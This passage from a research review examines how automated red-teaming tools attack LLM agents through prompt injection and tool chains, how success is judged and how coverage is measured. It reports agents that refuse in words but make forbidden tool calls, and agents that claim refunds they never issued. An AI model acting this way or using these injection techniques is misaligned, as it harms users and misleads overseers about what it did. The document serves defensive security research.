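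Another model compares successful and failed attempts and explains the difference. T-MAP also keeps the best request for each of the 64 combinations of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack, so that the search doesn't focus on one successful trick.

The experiment used GPT-5-mini as the agent's model and covered five services: code execution, Slack, Gmail, web browsing and file storage. T-MAP wrote 300 requests for each service during the search. Its best requests fully achieved their harmful goals in 57.8% of the combinations, compared with 32.5% for the best of four simpler methods. In a separate ablation, removing the graph lowered T-MAP's rate from 58.4% to 45.7%. Refusals barely changed, but the share of runs that ended in a tool error rose from 11% to 20%. The graph seems mainly to help the agent finish the chain once it has started.

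The graph may also help when an attack has to cross from one service to another. In three further tests, the agent had access to two or three services at once. Of the distinct tool sequences T-MAP found, 46% used more than one service, compared with 14% to 23% for the simpler methods.

In T-MAP, DeepSeek-V3.2 both writes the attacks and judges whether they succeed. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators on 96 examples, with a correlation of 0.83. The larger limitation is that the agents were tested without many of the permission checks and user confirmations that real products add, so T-MAP's success rate doesn't estimate how often these attacks would work in a finished product.

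Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) use less information about the target in *SIRAJ*. They call their method black-box because it doesn't use the agent's code or the model's internals. It still starts from a list of the agent's tools and has access to a trace of every run, which an ordinary customer usually couldn't get.

SIRAJ first uses the tool list to identify specific harms, such as leaking a password. For each harm, it writes several test cases meant to make the agent use different tools, with the attack coming from either the user or outside content. If the agent refuses, an attacker model uses the trace to revise the test, up to three times.

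SIRAJ produced an average of 28.4 different tool sequences for each agent and category of harm, compared with 5.8 for an existing set of fixed tests. Most of the difference comes from the number of tests, because SIRAJ generated 1,920 and the fixed set had 429. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's tests to 429, its average fell to 6.6.

Their test of feedback is better controlled. They gave the same attacker model its earlier prompts and told it that those prompts had failed, then repeated the experiment with the agent's traces added. The figures are success rates on test cases that the agent had initially refused.

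| Agent's model | Earlier prompts only | Earlier prompts and traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 52.2% |
| o4-mini | 49.6% | 55.8% |

Traces add five to eight percentage points. The attacker, the tool list and the number of attempts stay the same, so the traces are the most likely reason for the improvement.

### Comparing the evidence

The five main tools differ in what they attack and how they count success, so their headline results can't rank them.

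| Tool | Inside information | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChainFuzzer | Tool code and traces | Versions of itself with one part missing | 365 vulnerabilities, against 63 to 132 |
| AgentFuzz | Agent code and traces | LLMSmith | 34 vulnerabilities, against 10 |
| VeriGrey | Traces | A black-box fuzzer | 70.7% of goals, against 37.7% |
| T-MAP | Tool definitions and traces | Best of four simpler searches | 57.8% of combinations, against 32.5% |
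| SIRAJ | Tool definitions and traces | The same attacker without traces | 45.6% of refused tests, against 37.8% |

Wu et al. and Liu et al. chose their targets by searching GitHub for popular agents and ranking them by stars, which are users' bookmarks. This is a reasonable way to find widely used open-source software, but companies' private agents may have different tools and better controls. VeriGrey's main test uses an established benchmark, which gave its developers less freedom to choose favourable cases. SIRAJ's 16 test agents are simulations that GPT-5 assembled from existing sets of tools.

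The baselines are less convincing. Wu and colleagues state that testing single tools would miss most of the vulnerabilities they found. They cite AgentFuzz as an example of that approach but didn't run it. Thirteen of their 20 applications also appear in Liu and colleagues' study, where AgentFuzz found 31 vulnerabilities in them. The two studies' results don't show which tool is better, because the versions and models differ. AgentFuzz also stops after one success at each sink location, so it would count several routes to the same location once.

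The VeriGrey researchers had to write their own black-box fuzzer for comparison because the code for AgentVigil, the tool they modelled it on, wasn't available to them. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) introduced AgentVigil under an earlier name in *AgentFuzzer*. AgentVigil builds a high-quality set of starting prompts and has its own method of selecting from them, while the substitute starts from a standard template, keeps every variation and changes each one once. The original might have done better, which would have made VeriGrey's lead smaller.

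T-MAP's experiments offer some outside support for Zhou and colleagues' finding in SIRAJ that feedback helps. One of the four simpler methods revises each attack using its trace, in a way modelled on SIRAJ. It scored 15.6%, compared with 10.0% for a method that kept writing new attacks without using traces. This isn't a replication, because the targets and the measure of success are different.

AgentFuzz's individual findings have the best outside support. At least 23 of them have CVE identifiers, the standard labels for publicly known software flaws, and the study appeared at the peer-reviewed conference USENIX Security. The *Make Agent Defeat Agent* archive on the research repository Zenodo contains the code and a list of the application versions, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. T-MAP's code is also public. The ChainFuzzer preprint lists no CVE identifiers and has only a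 placeholder where the link to its code should be. Until outsiders can examine its 365 cases, that total deserves more caution than AgentFuzz's 34.

### How much does the map help?

Better results from traces or source code don't by themselves show that reconnaissance helps. Testers use reconnaissance to find out what the target can reach before they choose an attack, and traces to see what happened during it. Source code can serve both purposes, and can also help testers meet the conditions for an attack or recognise when it has succeeded.

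A controlled test would give both groups the same attacker model, targets, traces and definition of harm, but only one group would get the map. The time and tokens used to make the map would count towards that group's budget, since the other group could use them for more attacks. None of the papers on these five tools describes this experiment, though several of their ablations come close.

Without its chain-finding stage, ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number of single-tool vulnerabilities that the full system found. This version apparently tested tools only one at a time, so it could hardly have found the other 302, which involve several tools. The result doesn't show how many of those an adaptive attacker would have found by talking to the agent and trying different combinations.

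T-MAP's ablation is closer because both versions could try any sequence of tools. The version with the graph did better by 12.7 points. But T-MAP builds the graph from the results of its own attacks, so the comparison mostly measures how much remembering those results helps. Both versions also started with the full list of tools, which a reconnaissance stage would normally have to discover.

The closest match to a test of reconnaissance is AgentFuzz's comparison of starting requests. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities with requests based on the path through the code and 19 with general-purpose requests in the same time. The path-based requests used information taken from the code before the first attack, as reconnaissance would. However, both versions still had the sink locations and used the code to guide later attempts. Each version also had only five minutes per sink location, so the one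 with general-purpose requests might have caught up with more time.

Lv and colleagues tested Aider without the graph, and their results also suggest that the graph helps, but they made this comparison on only one agent. Together, these results make it plausible that a map helps, especially when an attack takes several steps, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

The experiments also cover only part of what a company would want to map. Each tested one agent application at a time, so none included a path like Fogel's, from a support agent to another team's deployment agent. To test that path, someone would have to collect traces from both agents and match the message one sent with the message the other received.

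## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A tester can judge an attack by the agent's reply, its tool calls or what changed in the connected systems. The same attack may count as a success by one of these measures and a failure by another.

### Four oracles and one refund

Suppose an attacker emails a company's support agent an instruction to refund $200 to the attacker's card, and an employee then asks the agent to summarise the inbox. Four kinds of oracle could decide whether the attack worked:

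- String matching searches the reply for phrases such as "refund issued", as garak's detectors do for signs of a jailbreak.
- A language-model judge reads the reply and decides whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.
- A tool-call check searches the trace for a call to the refund tool with the attacker's card number.
- An environment check looks for the payment in the payment service's records, much as AgentDojo checks its simulated bank.

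The table shows whether each oracle would report a successful attack.

| What happened | String matching | Judge reading the reply | Tool-call check | Environment check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid and replied with an ordinary summary | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent paid, but replied that it couldn't issue refunds | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The agent claimed a refund that it never issued | Yes | Probably | No | No |
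| The agent called the refund tool, but the payment service rejected the call | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply | Yes | No |

The environment check is right about the money in all four cases. But the rejected call still matters, because the agent obeyed the attacker and only the payment service stopped it. The benchmark *LivePI* (2026) therefore gives a judge the full trace and evidence from the environment, and has it score separately whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

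Environment checks miss cases where the agent reads data without changing it, unless the tester also checks the trace or an access log. They can also miss a skipped step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, and the payment looks the same as a proper refund. When the harm is in the text, as when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, no records change and the tester has to rely on string matching, a judge or a person.

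### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An oracle that reads only the final reply will pass a run in which the model refuses but also makes a forbidden tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, requested forbidden actions, and scored the tool calls separately from the final reply. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) where its final reply was a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

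Some of the cases are less serious than they sound. An agent may have opened a patient's record, noticed that it was private and then refused to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira also counted calls that a control blocked, and in most of the fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data broke the rules. Their check flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, and 14% of those runs for DeepSeek V3.2.

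The mismatch probably arises because developers mostly train and test refusals in text, while a tool call is a separate kind of output. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so the weaker signal is at best a partial explanation. The chat and tool versions were also worded differently and run separately, which may account for some of the gap.

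One of Cartagena and Teixeira's traces suggests another reason. Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided not to help, then requested four production credentials on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The controls blocked the requests in that run, but without them the agent would have obtained the credentials.

### Claiming an action that never happened

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 published runs of a customer-service benchmark, of which 1,730 had failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by confirming a refund that didn't exist.

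Judges were poor at spotting this. None of the five models that Advani tried scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task specification. They seem to have taken a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job. These were ordinary tasks with no attacker, but a red team has the same problem when an agent announces a harmful action, as with the $900 withdrawal that Palo Alto Networks reported.

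A judge that reads the whole trace can do much better if it has the right instructions. Mohammadi took correct runs of a simulated support desk and introduced one fault into each copy. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. A mid-sized model that saw only the request and the reply didn't detect these faults. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them, depending on the type, but flagged the fault-free originals just as often.

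When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. When the fault was an invented promise to the customer, it always caught one of the four promises used but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. A smaller model flagged every correct run, which is why a tester should also give the judge some correct runs. These results come from two models and artificial faults, so they don't show how well such a judge would detect real attacks.

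### The Fujitsu comparison

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu measured how often four scanners misjudged whether their own attacks had succeeded. They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval (Meta's code-focused test suite), running about 5,000 prompts against four models: Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared these labels with the scanners' verdicts.

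The paper reports an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. This is the worst result for any combination of scanner, attack category and model, not an average for garak or the four scanners. It comes from running garak's "context and continuation" attacks, which exploit a model's biases, on Command R. The wording suggests that garak's detectors missed 37% of the attacks that had worked, but the paper derives the figure from a "margin of error" of 26.4% without showing the calculation. Garak reported a success rate of 23% for the same combination, which is smaller than the margin. The category had only 90 hand-labelled prompts, apparently for all four models together, so the 37% is probably based on a few dozen examples at most.

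Other figures in the paper also need care. It gives one margin of error as 0.05%, in a category with 60 labelled prompts, where a single mistake would amount to 1.7%. Some of the smallest entries may be fractions printed as percentages. Brokman and colleagues rank PyRIT's judge as the most reliable, but if those entries are fractions, Giskard's comes out slightly ahead on a simple average.

The individual mistakes are easier to interpret. One of garak's detectors searched for a role-play name followed by a colon, so it missed a successful jailbreak in which the model had left out the colon. Giskard's string matching treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal, though the model had used the word to say that it was willing to produce unethical content. In one reply that contained both a refusal and the forbidden advice, PyRIT's judge identified the advice but scored the attack as failed because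 it counted any refusal as a failure.

Brokman and colleagues left out ambiguous replies, so the scanners may make more mistakes in ordinary use. The scanners were also versions from the second half of 2024, so the figures shouldn't be used to rate the current releases.

### Judges since 2024

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, on replies that people had labelled. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Even when the judges were almost unanimous, they were sometimes wrong.

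The sample was unusually hard, though. The researchers labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. A judge could do badly on these replies and well on a normal mix. StrongREJECT's own result is perhaps more worrying: people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints that percentage beside the harmless replies, apparently by mistake.)

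Other recent results are better. The judge in *RedDarwin* (2026), which counted an attack as successful only if the reply complied fully, agreed with one human annotator on 95 of 100 replies and with another on 96. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges on the same 279 conversations using the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%, so the comparison let the researchers choose a much better judge than they might have otherwise.

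Some judges now work well on particular kinds of attack, and researchers have better methods for checking them. But none of these papers shows that a judge will stay accurate when the target or the attack changes, so a tester should still label a sample of the target's own replies, including some that the judge didn't flag.

### When few attacks succeed

Even a fairly accurate oracle can produce mostly false alarms if successful attacks are rare. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 attacks and 2% of them succeed. The oracle catches 90% of the successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the failures (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 180 successes and 490 failures, so about 73% of its flags are false alarms.

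| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Attack failed | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The oracle flags 6.7% of the attacks as successful, more than three times the true success rate, and only 180 of the 670 flags (about 27%) are correct. The false positive rate matters most here because so many of the attacks fail. Cutting that rate to 1% would leave 98 false alarms, and 65% of the flags would be correct.

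Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship. If α is the true success rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the expected value of the reported ASR is

ASR = sα + f(1 − α).

A tester who knows s and f can rearrange this to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives back 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from human labels, applying this kind of correction, and reporting a confidence interval. The interval is important because small errors in f have large effects on the result. If f were 6% instead of 5%, the same 6.7% would imply a true rate of only 0.8%.

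A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attacks truly break 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%, which makes one system look safer than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of error rates for several models without a good reason.

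Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. If an attack never works and the oracle wrongly flags 5% of failures at random, the chance of at least one flag is 40% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. An ASR@100 from this oracle would be almost meaningless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes many random variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

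A tester can weed out many of these false alarms by reviewing the flagged replies by hand. Checking 670 flagged replies is much less work than checking all 10,000. This review won't find the 20 successes that the oracle missed, and sampling is unlikely to find them either, since a random sample of 100 unflagged replies would contain none of them about 81% of the time.

### What makes a finding usable

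Fogel argues that a finding should connect the entry point, the tool the attacker used and the data they reached to the effect on the business. Engineers can't tell what to fix from a report that "the agent responded to an adversarial prompt". For the refund attack, a usable finding might be that anyone who can email the support address can have $200 sent to their own card, and that the attack worked in 7 of 20 runs. It would include the email, the tool call with its arguments, and the payment record.

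To show how often the attack works, the tester should repeat it from a clean start, with the same model version and settings, and report the failures as well as the successes. Repetition also helps to rule out false alarms. If an oracle randomly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes, it will do so for three or more of ten failed runs only about 1% of the time. But repetition won't expose systematic errors, such as a detector misreading a particular word in every run, so the tester should also confirm the result with a different kind of oracle.

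An attack that rarely works may succeed once and then fail in every repeat. If payment records show that the agent issued a refund in the first run after reading a malicious email, the finding is still valid, and the repeats help estimate how often the attack works. The tester should also run the same task without the email. If the agent still issues the refund, the email didn't cause it.

A tester also has to show that the attacker gained something they weren't entitled to. Fogel warns about vendors who run a command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code safely, and call it a breach even though they never escaped the sandbox. A coding agent is supposed to run code in its sandbox, so listing the files there at a user's request isn't a breach. Fogel makes the same complaint about "unauthorized actions" that are part of the agent's normal job. To avoid such false findings,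 the tester should write down before the test what the attacker is already allowed to do. A real breach would go beyond that, for example by reading files on the machine that hosts the sandbox.

An attacker can also cross a security boundary without leaving the sandbox. If a stranger's web page makes the agent run code there, the stranger has gained access that belonged to the user, and the code may be able to read the user's files or send them elsewhere. The same command would be normal use if the user had requested it. Reviewers can't tell who requested it from a log of the command alone, so the trace has to start with the message or document that supplied the instruction.

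## How coverage depends on prompt variety and on the mapped attack surface

A confirmed finding shows one way to attack a system, but to measure coverage, testers also have to count what there was to test. They may count prompts, attack techniques, kinds of harm, or paths from a source to a sink, so two reports can both claim high coverage after testing very different things.

### What each measure counts

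The number of possible prompts has no limit, so researchers usually measure how much the prompts differ from one another. One method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model called an encoder produces to represent a text's meaning. If each of k attacks has an embedding x of length 1, their embedding diversity is the average distance between pairs:

D = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ (1 − xᵢ · xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

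The product xᵢ · xⱼ is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for unrelated ones. If two of three attacks are identical and the third is unrelated to both, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, so D is 0.67.

Technique coverage starts from a fixed list of techniques:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one successful attack / techniques on the list.

Surface coverage starts from the map:

surface coverage = source-to-sink paths exercised / source-to-sink paths on the map.

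By this measure, ChainFuzzer covered 93% of its candidate chains, finding reliable requests for 2,213 of 2,388. The figure excludes any chains missing from the candidate list.

Technique coverage counts only the techniques that succeeded, while surface coverage counts every path the test exercised. If a target resists every attack, its technique coverage is 0% however thorough the test was. The figure therefore depends on both the attacker and the target, so a tester should also report which techniques the tool tried.

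Harm categories can serve as the denominator too. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, combine 14 categories of forbidden content with eight languages, which makes 112 cells. Their formula is

coverage = (1/PL) × Σₚ Σₗ [xₚₗ > N],

where P is the number of categories, L the number of languages, and xₚₗ the number of distinct successful prompts for category p in language l. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In their tests the attacker gets 10,000 tries and N is 1,000. A cell in which 900 different attacks worked would therefore count as uncovered, so the threshold matters when the target is fairly robust.

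### Different words, same harm

Varied wording doesn't guarantee varied content. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared their attacker with an earlier one called CALM. The two scored about the same for variety of wording (0.22 for RedTopic and 0.21 for CALM), but for variety of topic RedTopic scored 0.14 and CALM only 0.01, because CALM kept writing about assassins. RedTopic's result isn't surprising, since its developers trained it to raise the topic score. CALM's result is more informative because its developers explicitly rewarded varied wording and still got a narrow range of harms.

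The choice of encoder also affects the diversity score. Ding and colleagues found that a set of prompts solely about economic harm had 34% of a mixed set's topic diversity when measured with one encoder and 79% with another. An embedding score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the encoder, and scores from different encoders shouldn't be compared.

### The weakest point

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so leaving out a technique can make a target look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this with a simple inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a target survives the best available attacks from class c. If C contains all the classes and a test includes only the subset S, then

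min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C.

Suppose a target survives obfuscated attacks in 95% of scenarios, social pressure in 90%, and fake formatting in 40%. A test that leaves out fake formatting would put the worst case at 90%. Even 40% may be too optimistic, because an attacker can choose a different type of attack for each scenario. If the three types break different scenarios, together they break 75% (5% + 10% + 60%), and the target survives all three in only 25%.

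A general adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily find the weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google safety report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived such an attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to injections that imitate a new turn of the conversation, the model survived in 36%. The general attacker could presumably have used the same technique, but it evidently didn't use it well enough.

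In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap for Grok 4.1 Fast. The RedQueen attack succeeded 1.5% of the time and the X-Teaming attack 90.5%. X-Teaming coordinates several attacking agents, so some of the difference may come from greater effort per attack.

### AutoPI's broad search

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to find many kinds of successful injection. It works through PIAtlas, a taxonomy they present in *SoK: PIAtlas*. The taxonomy sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the attacker's goal or where the text appears. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and AutoPI adds one more sub-technique.

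In each scenario, AutoPI first tries AgentDojo's fixed injection. If this fails, an attacker model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. AutoPI then revises each failed injection up to three times, guided by a judge's explanation of why it failed. AutoPI stops at the first success or after 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

The main experiment tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo's 949 cases. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers. CtH ("Climbing the Hill") is a model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and AutoDojo uses a language model to optimise injections without prior training.

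| Attacker | Techniques that succeeded (of 34) | ASR at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed injection (one attempt) | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, broad search | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed injection | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% |
| CtH | 21 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 62.2%, without the office suite |

The comparison allows each adaptive attacker roughly as much computing power as AutoPI's broad search, including any training. That gave CtH 41 attempts per scenario and PIMiner 32. AutoDojo used about three times its allowance, so its ASR may be too high for this comparison. The technique counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs of 100 attempts, in which CtH's ASR reached 87.4%. CtH thus broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broad search, with ten fewer techniques.

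The two versions of AutoPI allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same attacker model and software. With 529 attempts each, the narrow search, which revises the fixed injection, broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the broad search broke 42.9% using 31. The narrow search had found all its techniques by the hundredth attempt, when the broad search had found 24 of its 31. The narrow search, or CtH, is better for estimating how often an attacker would succeed, while the broad search is more useful for collecting varied examples to train a defence.

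### Checking AutoPI's lead

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. Damianakis and Psounis therefore drew random samples of 98 successes from each attacker and averaged the number of techniques per sample. AutoPI's broad search averaged 22.9, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. AutoPI still leads, but its margin over PIMiner falls from nine techniques to 2.5.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoPI, because about a quarter of its successes came from the fixed injection it tries first. When the researchers excluded the scenarios this injection could break and compared 132 successes from each attacker, AutoPI averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8.

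Damianakis and Psounis also acknowledge that their coverage measure is circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, the same list they use to measure its coverage. To reduce the problem, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful injection three times from the text alone, without knowing which attacker wrote it. For 73% of the successes from AutoPI's sweep, the labels included the sub-technique AutoPI had intended, so the labels don't merely repeat its instructions. But the researchers still chose the taxonomy, and the attackers could rank differently under another one.

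Embedding diversity is a check that doesn't use the taxonomy, and its results are mixed. With one encoder, AutoPI scored 0.47 and PIMiner 0.45. With another, PIMiner scored 0.53, more than any version of AutoPI. AutoPI led with both encoders when the researchers excluded the scenarios that the fixed injection could break. One weakness of this check is that an attacker can raise the score with superficial edits, such as changing capital letters.

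The ranking reversed on a second benchmark, IPI Arena. It has only 41 scenarios, so the researchers compared eight successes from each attacker. PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques, CtH 13.5 and AutoPI 8.8. PIMiner's injections combine about five techniques each, while AutoPI's usually contain one or two. The counts include every technique in a successful injection, even those that didn't help it work. On AgentDojo, AutoPI took the lead only with samples of about 60 or more.

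Too few attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to rank the attackers. AutoPI's broad search broke 6 of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke 5 each, and the fixed injection that AutoPI tries first broke 4 on its own. The rest of AutoPI's search therefore added two scenarios, and AutoPI had 529 attempts per scenario, while CtH had 100.

These six successes covered nine techniques in five of the six classes. According to the paper's summary, AutoPI covered 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals, but this compares its five classes with four for CtH and one for AutoDojo. AutoPI's search was designed to try all 34 techniques, so the low counts mostly reflect Haiku's resistance.

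### Why attackers converge

Repeating whatever has worked is a sensible strategy for an attacker rewarded only for success. More than 99% of CtH's successful injections contain a claim of some kind of authority, and 95% contain an appeal to an obligation. PIMiner's most common technique appears in 93% of its successes, while no technique in AutoPI's broad search appears in more than 72%.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against models that were learning to resist it. With only one defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against several models with different weaknesses encouraged it to examine each target and adapt.

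In one demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned different strategies for different models. But Wallace and colleagues judged the finished attacker's diversity by reading its attacks. They don't report technique coverage that other researchers could compare with AutoPI's. Google rewards its own red teaming system for new manipulation techniques instead of new wording, according to Damianakis and Psounis, but hasn't published its list of techniques or its coverage.

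Convergence also affects defences, because developers train models on the attacks that red teaming tools produce. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment by He, Wang and colleagues in which the attacks added to the training data clustered around two templates. The extra training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Quality-diversity search is meant to prevent convergence by making attacks compete only with others of their own kind. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a grid with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other, and searches for a strong attack for every cell. For example, only another role-play attack about fraud could displace the existing one, however strong the attacks in other cells were. T-MAP uses a similar grid with 64 cells. However, people define these grids in advance, so the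 search has no cell for a kind of attack they didn't think of.

### Coverage with a map

He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, combine broad search with reconnaissance in *ASPIRE*. They start from the agent's tools and data sources and build a graph of how an injection could reach a harmful action. They count each distinct combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment (the place where the attacker's text enters) as one vulnerability. For example, a fake action item in a calendar that makes the agent send an email would be one vulnerability.

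Two language-model "experts" choose the tests. One explores untested parts of the graph, and the other repeats and extends promising results. An experiment on AgentDojo shows what each contributes.

| Version | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploration alone found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as exploitation alone, although a smaller share of its tests succeeded. These per-test success rates aren't comparable with AutoPI's percentages, which measure the share of scenarios broken at least once in up to 529 attempts.

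ASR and coverage can also rank defences differently. MELON lowered ASPIRE's success rate only from 52.4% to 51.0%, but removed 18 of the 96 distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%). PI-Guard lowered the success rate further, to 42.0%, but removed only 12 vulnerabilities.

The experiments don't show how much the map itself helped. ASPIRE's success rate fell to zero without the graph, but the experts rely on the graph to propose tests, so removing it may have disabled much of the system. ASPIRE also beat VeriGrey and two other attackers, which almost never succeeded against the same target. But ASPIRE could write both the user's request and the injection, whereas VeriGrey had to use the benchmark's fixed user tasks. Being able to write both makes an attack easier to arrange and doesn't require a map.

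He, Mitra and colleagues report that ASPIRE covered 98.4% of tools and all the environments. Coverage of paths can be much lower, because paths link tools and environments in many combinations. If an agent has ten sources and ten sinks and every source can reach every sink, ten tests can include every source and sink but only 10 of the 100 source-sink pairs. A report of surface coverage should therefore state whether it counts components or whole paths.

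Variety can also differ from one axis to another. He, Mitra and colleagues measure how evenly the successes are spread across K categories with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K,

where pᵢ is the share of vulnerabilities in category i. H is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every vulnerability falls in one category. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, H was 0.78 for injection methods and 0.90 for consequences. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it was 0.77 for methods but only 0.59 for consequences. The smaller model varied its methods almost as evenly but concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

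### What public benchmarks cover

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, looked for gaps in public benchmarks. All four researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI red teaming and so has an interest in showing that free benchmarks are incomplete. They collected attacks from 932 papers and built a matrix of six techniques and four attack targets: safety rules, control of the system and its tools, private information, and availability of the service.

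Together, three benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if partly covered cells are excluded. HarmBench, which tests models with harmful requests, covered four cells in the row for safety rules, two of them only partly. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test indirect injection, covered the same two cells. Adding three more jailbreak benchmarks didn't fill any further cells.

None of the six benchmarks tested attacks that make a service slow, expensive or unavailable, or attacks on a model's internals. A company that uses a hosted model through an API could reasonably drop many of the attacks on internals from its own list. Without the column for those attacks, the benchmarks would cover 6 of 20 cells, or 30%.

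The 25% figure also weights every cell equally. The taxonomy behind the matrix has 507 entries, and about 80% of them fall in the six covered cells because researchers have concentrated on jailbreaks. Leaving out the two partly covered cells lowers that share to about 55%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of entries depends more on what researchers have studied than on how dangerous the attacks are. Equal weighting doesn't measure danger either, since a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

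The taxonomy has at least one questionable boundary. It lists no attacks in the cell for stealing information through indirect injection, although AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test this. Iyer and colleagues probably classified such attacks elsewhere. The audit is good evidence that popular benchmarks neglect whole kinds of attack, but its exact percentage depends on how the researchers defined the matrix's cells.

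### Eight paths and 34 techniques

Suppose a company's agent has eight mapped source-to-sink paths and a tester has 34 techniques, which makes 8 × 34 = 272 combinations. A chat-only tool can reach three of the paths and tries every technique on each. A mapping tool reaches all eight paths but tries only one technique on each.

| | Chat-only tool | Mapping tool | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths tried | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
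| Techniques tried | 34 of 34 (100%) | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Combinations tried | 102 of 272 (37.5%) | 8 of 272 (2.9%) | 107 of 272 (39.3%) |

The chat-only tool misses any vulnerability on the other five paths. The mapping tool tests those paths, but with only one technique, so if the agent happens to resist that technique on one path, the tester may wrongly conclude that the path is safe. Good coverage therefore requires both prompt variety and a mapped attack surface.

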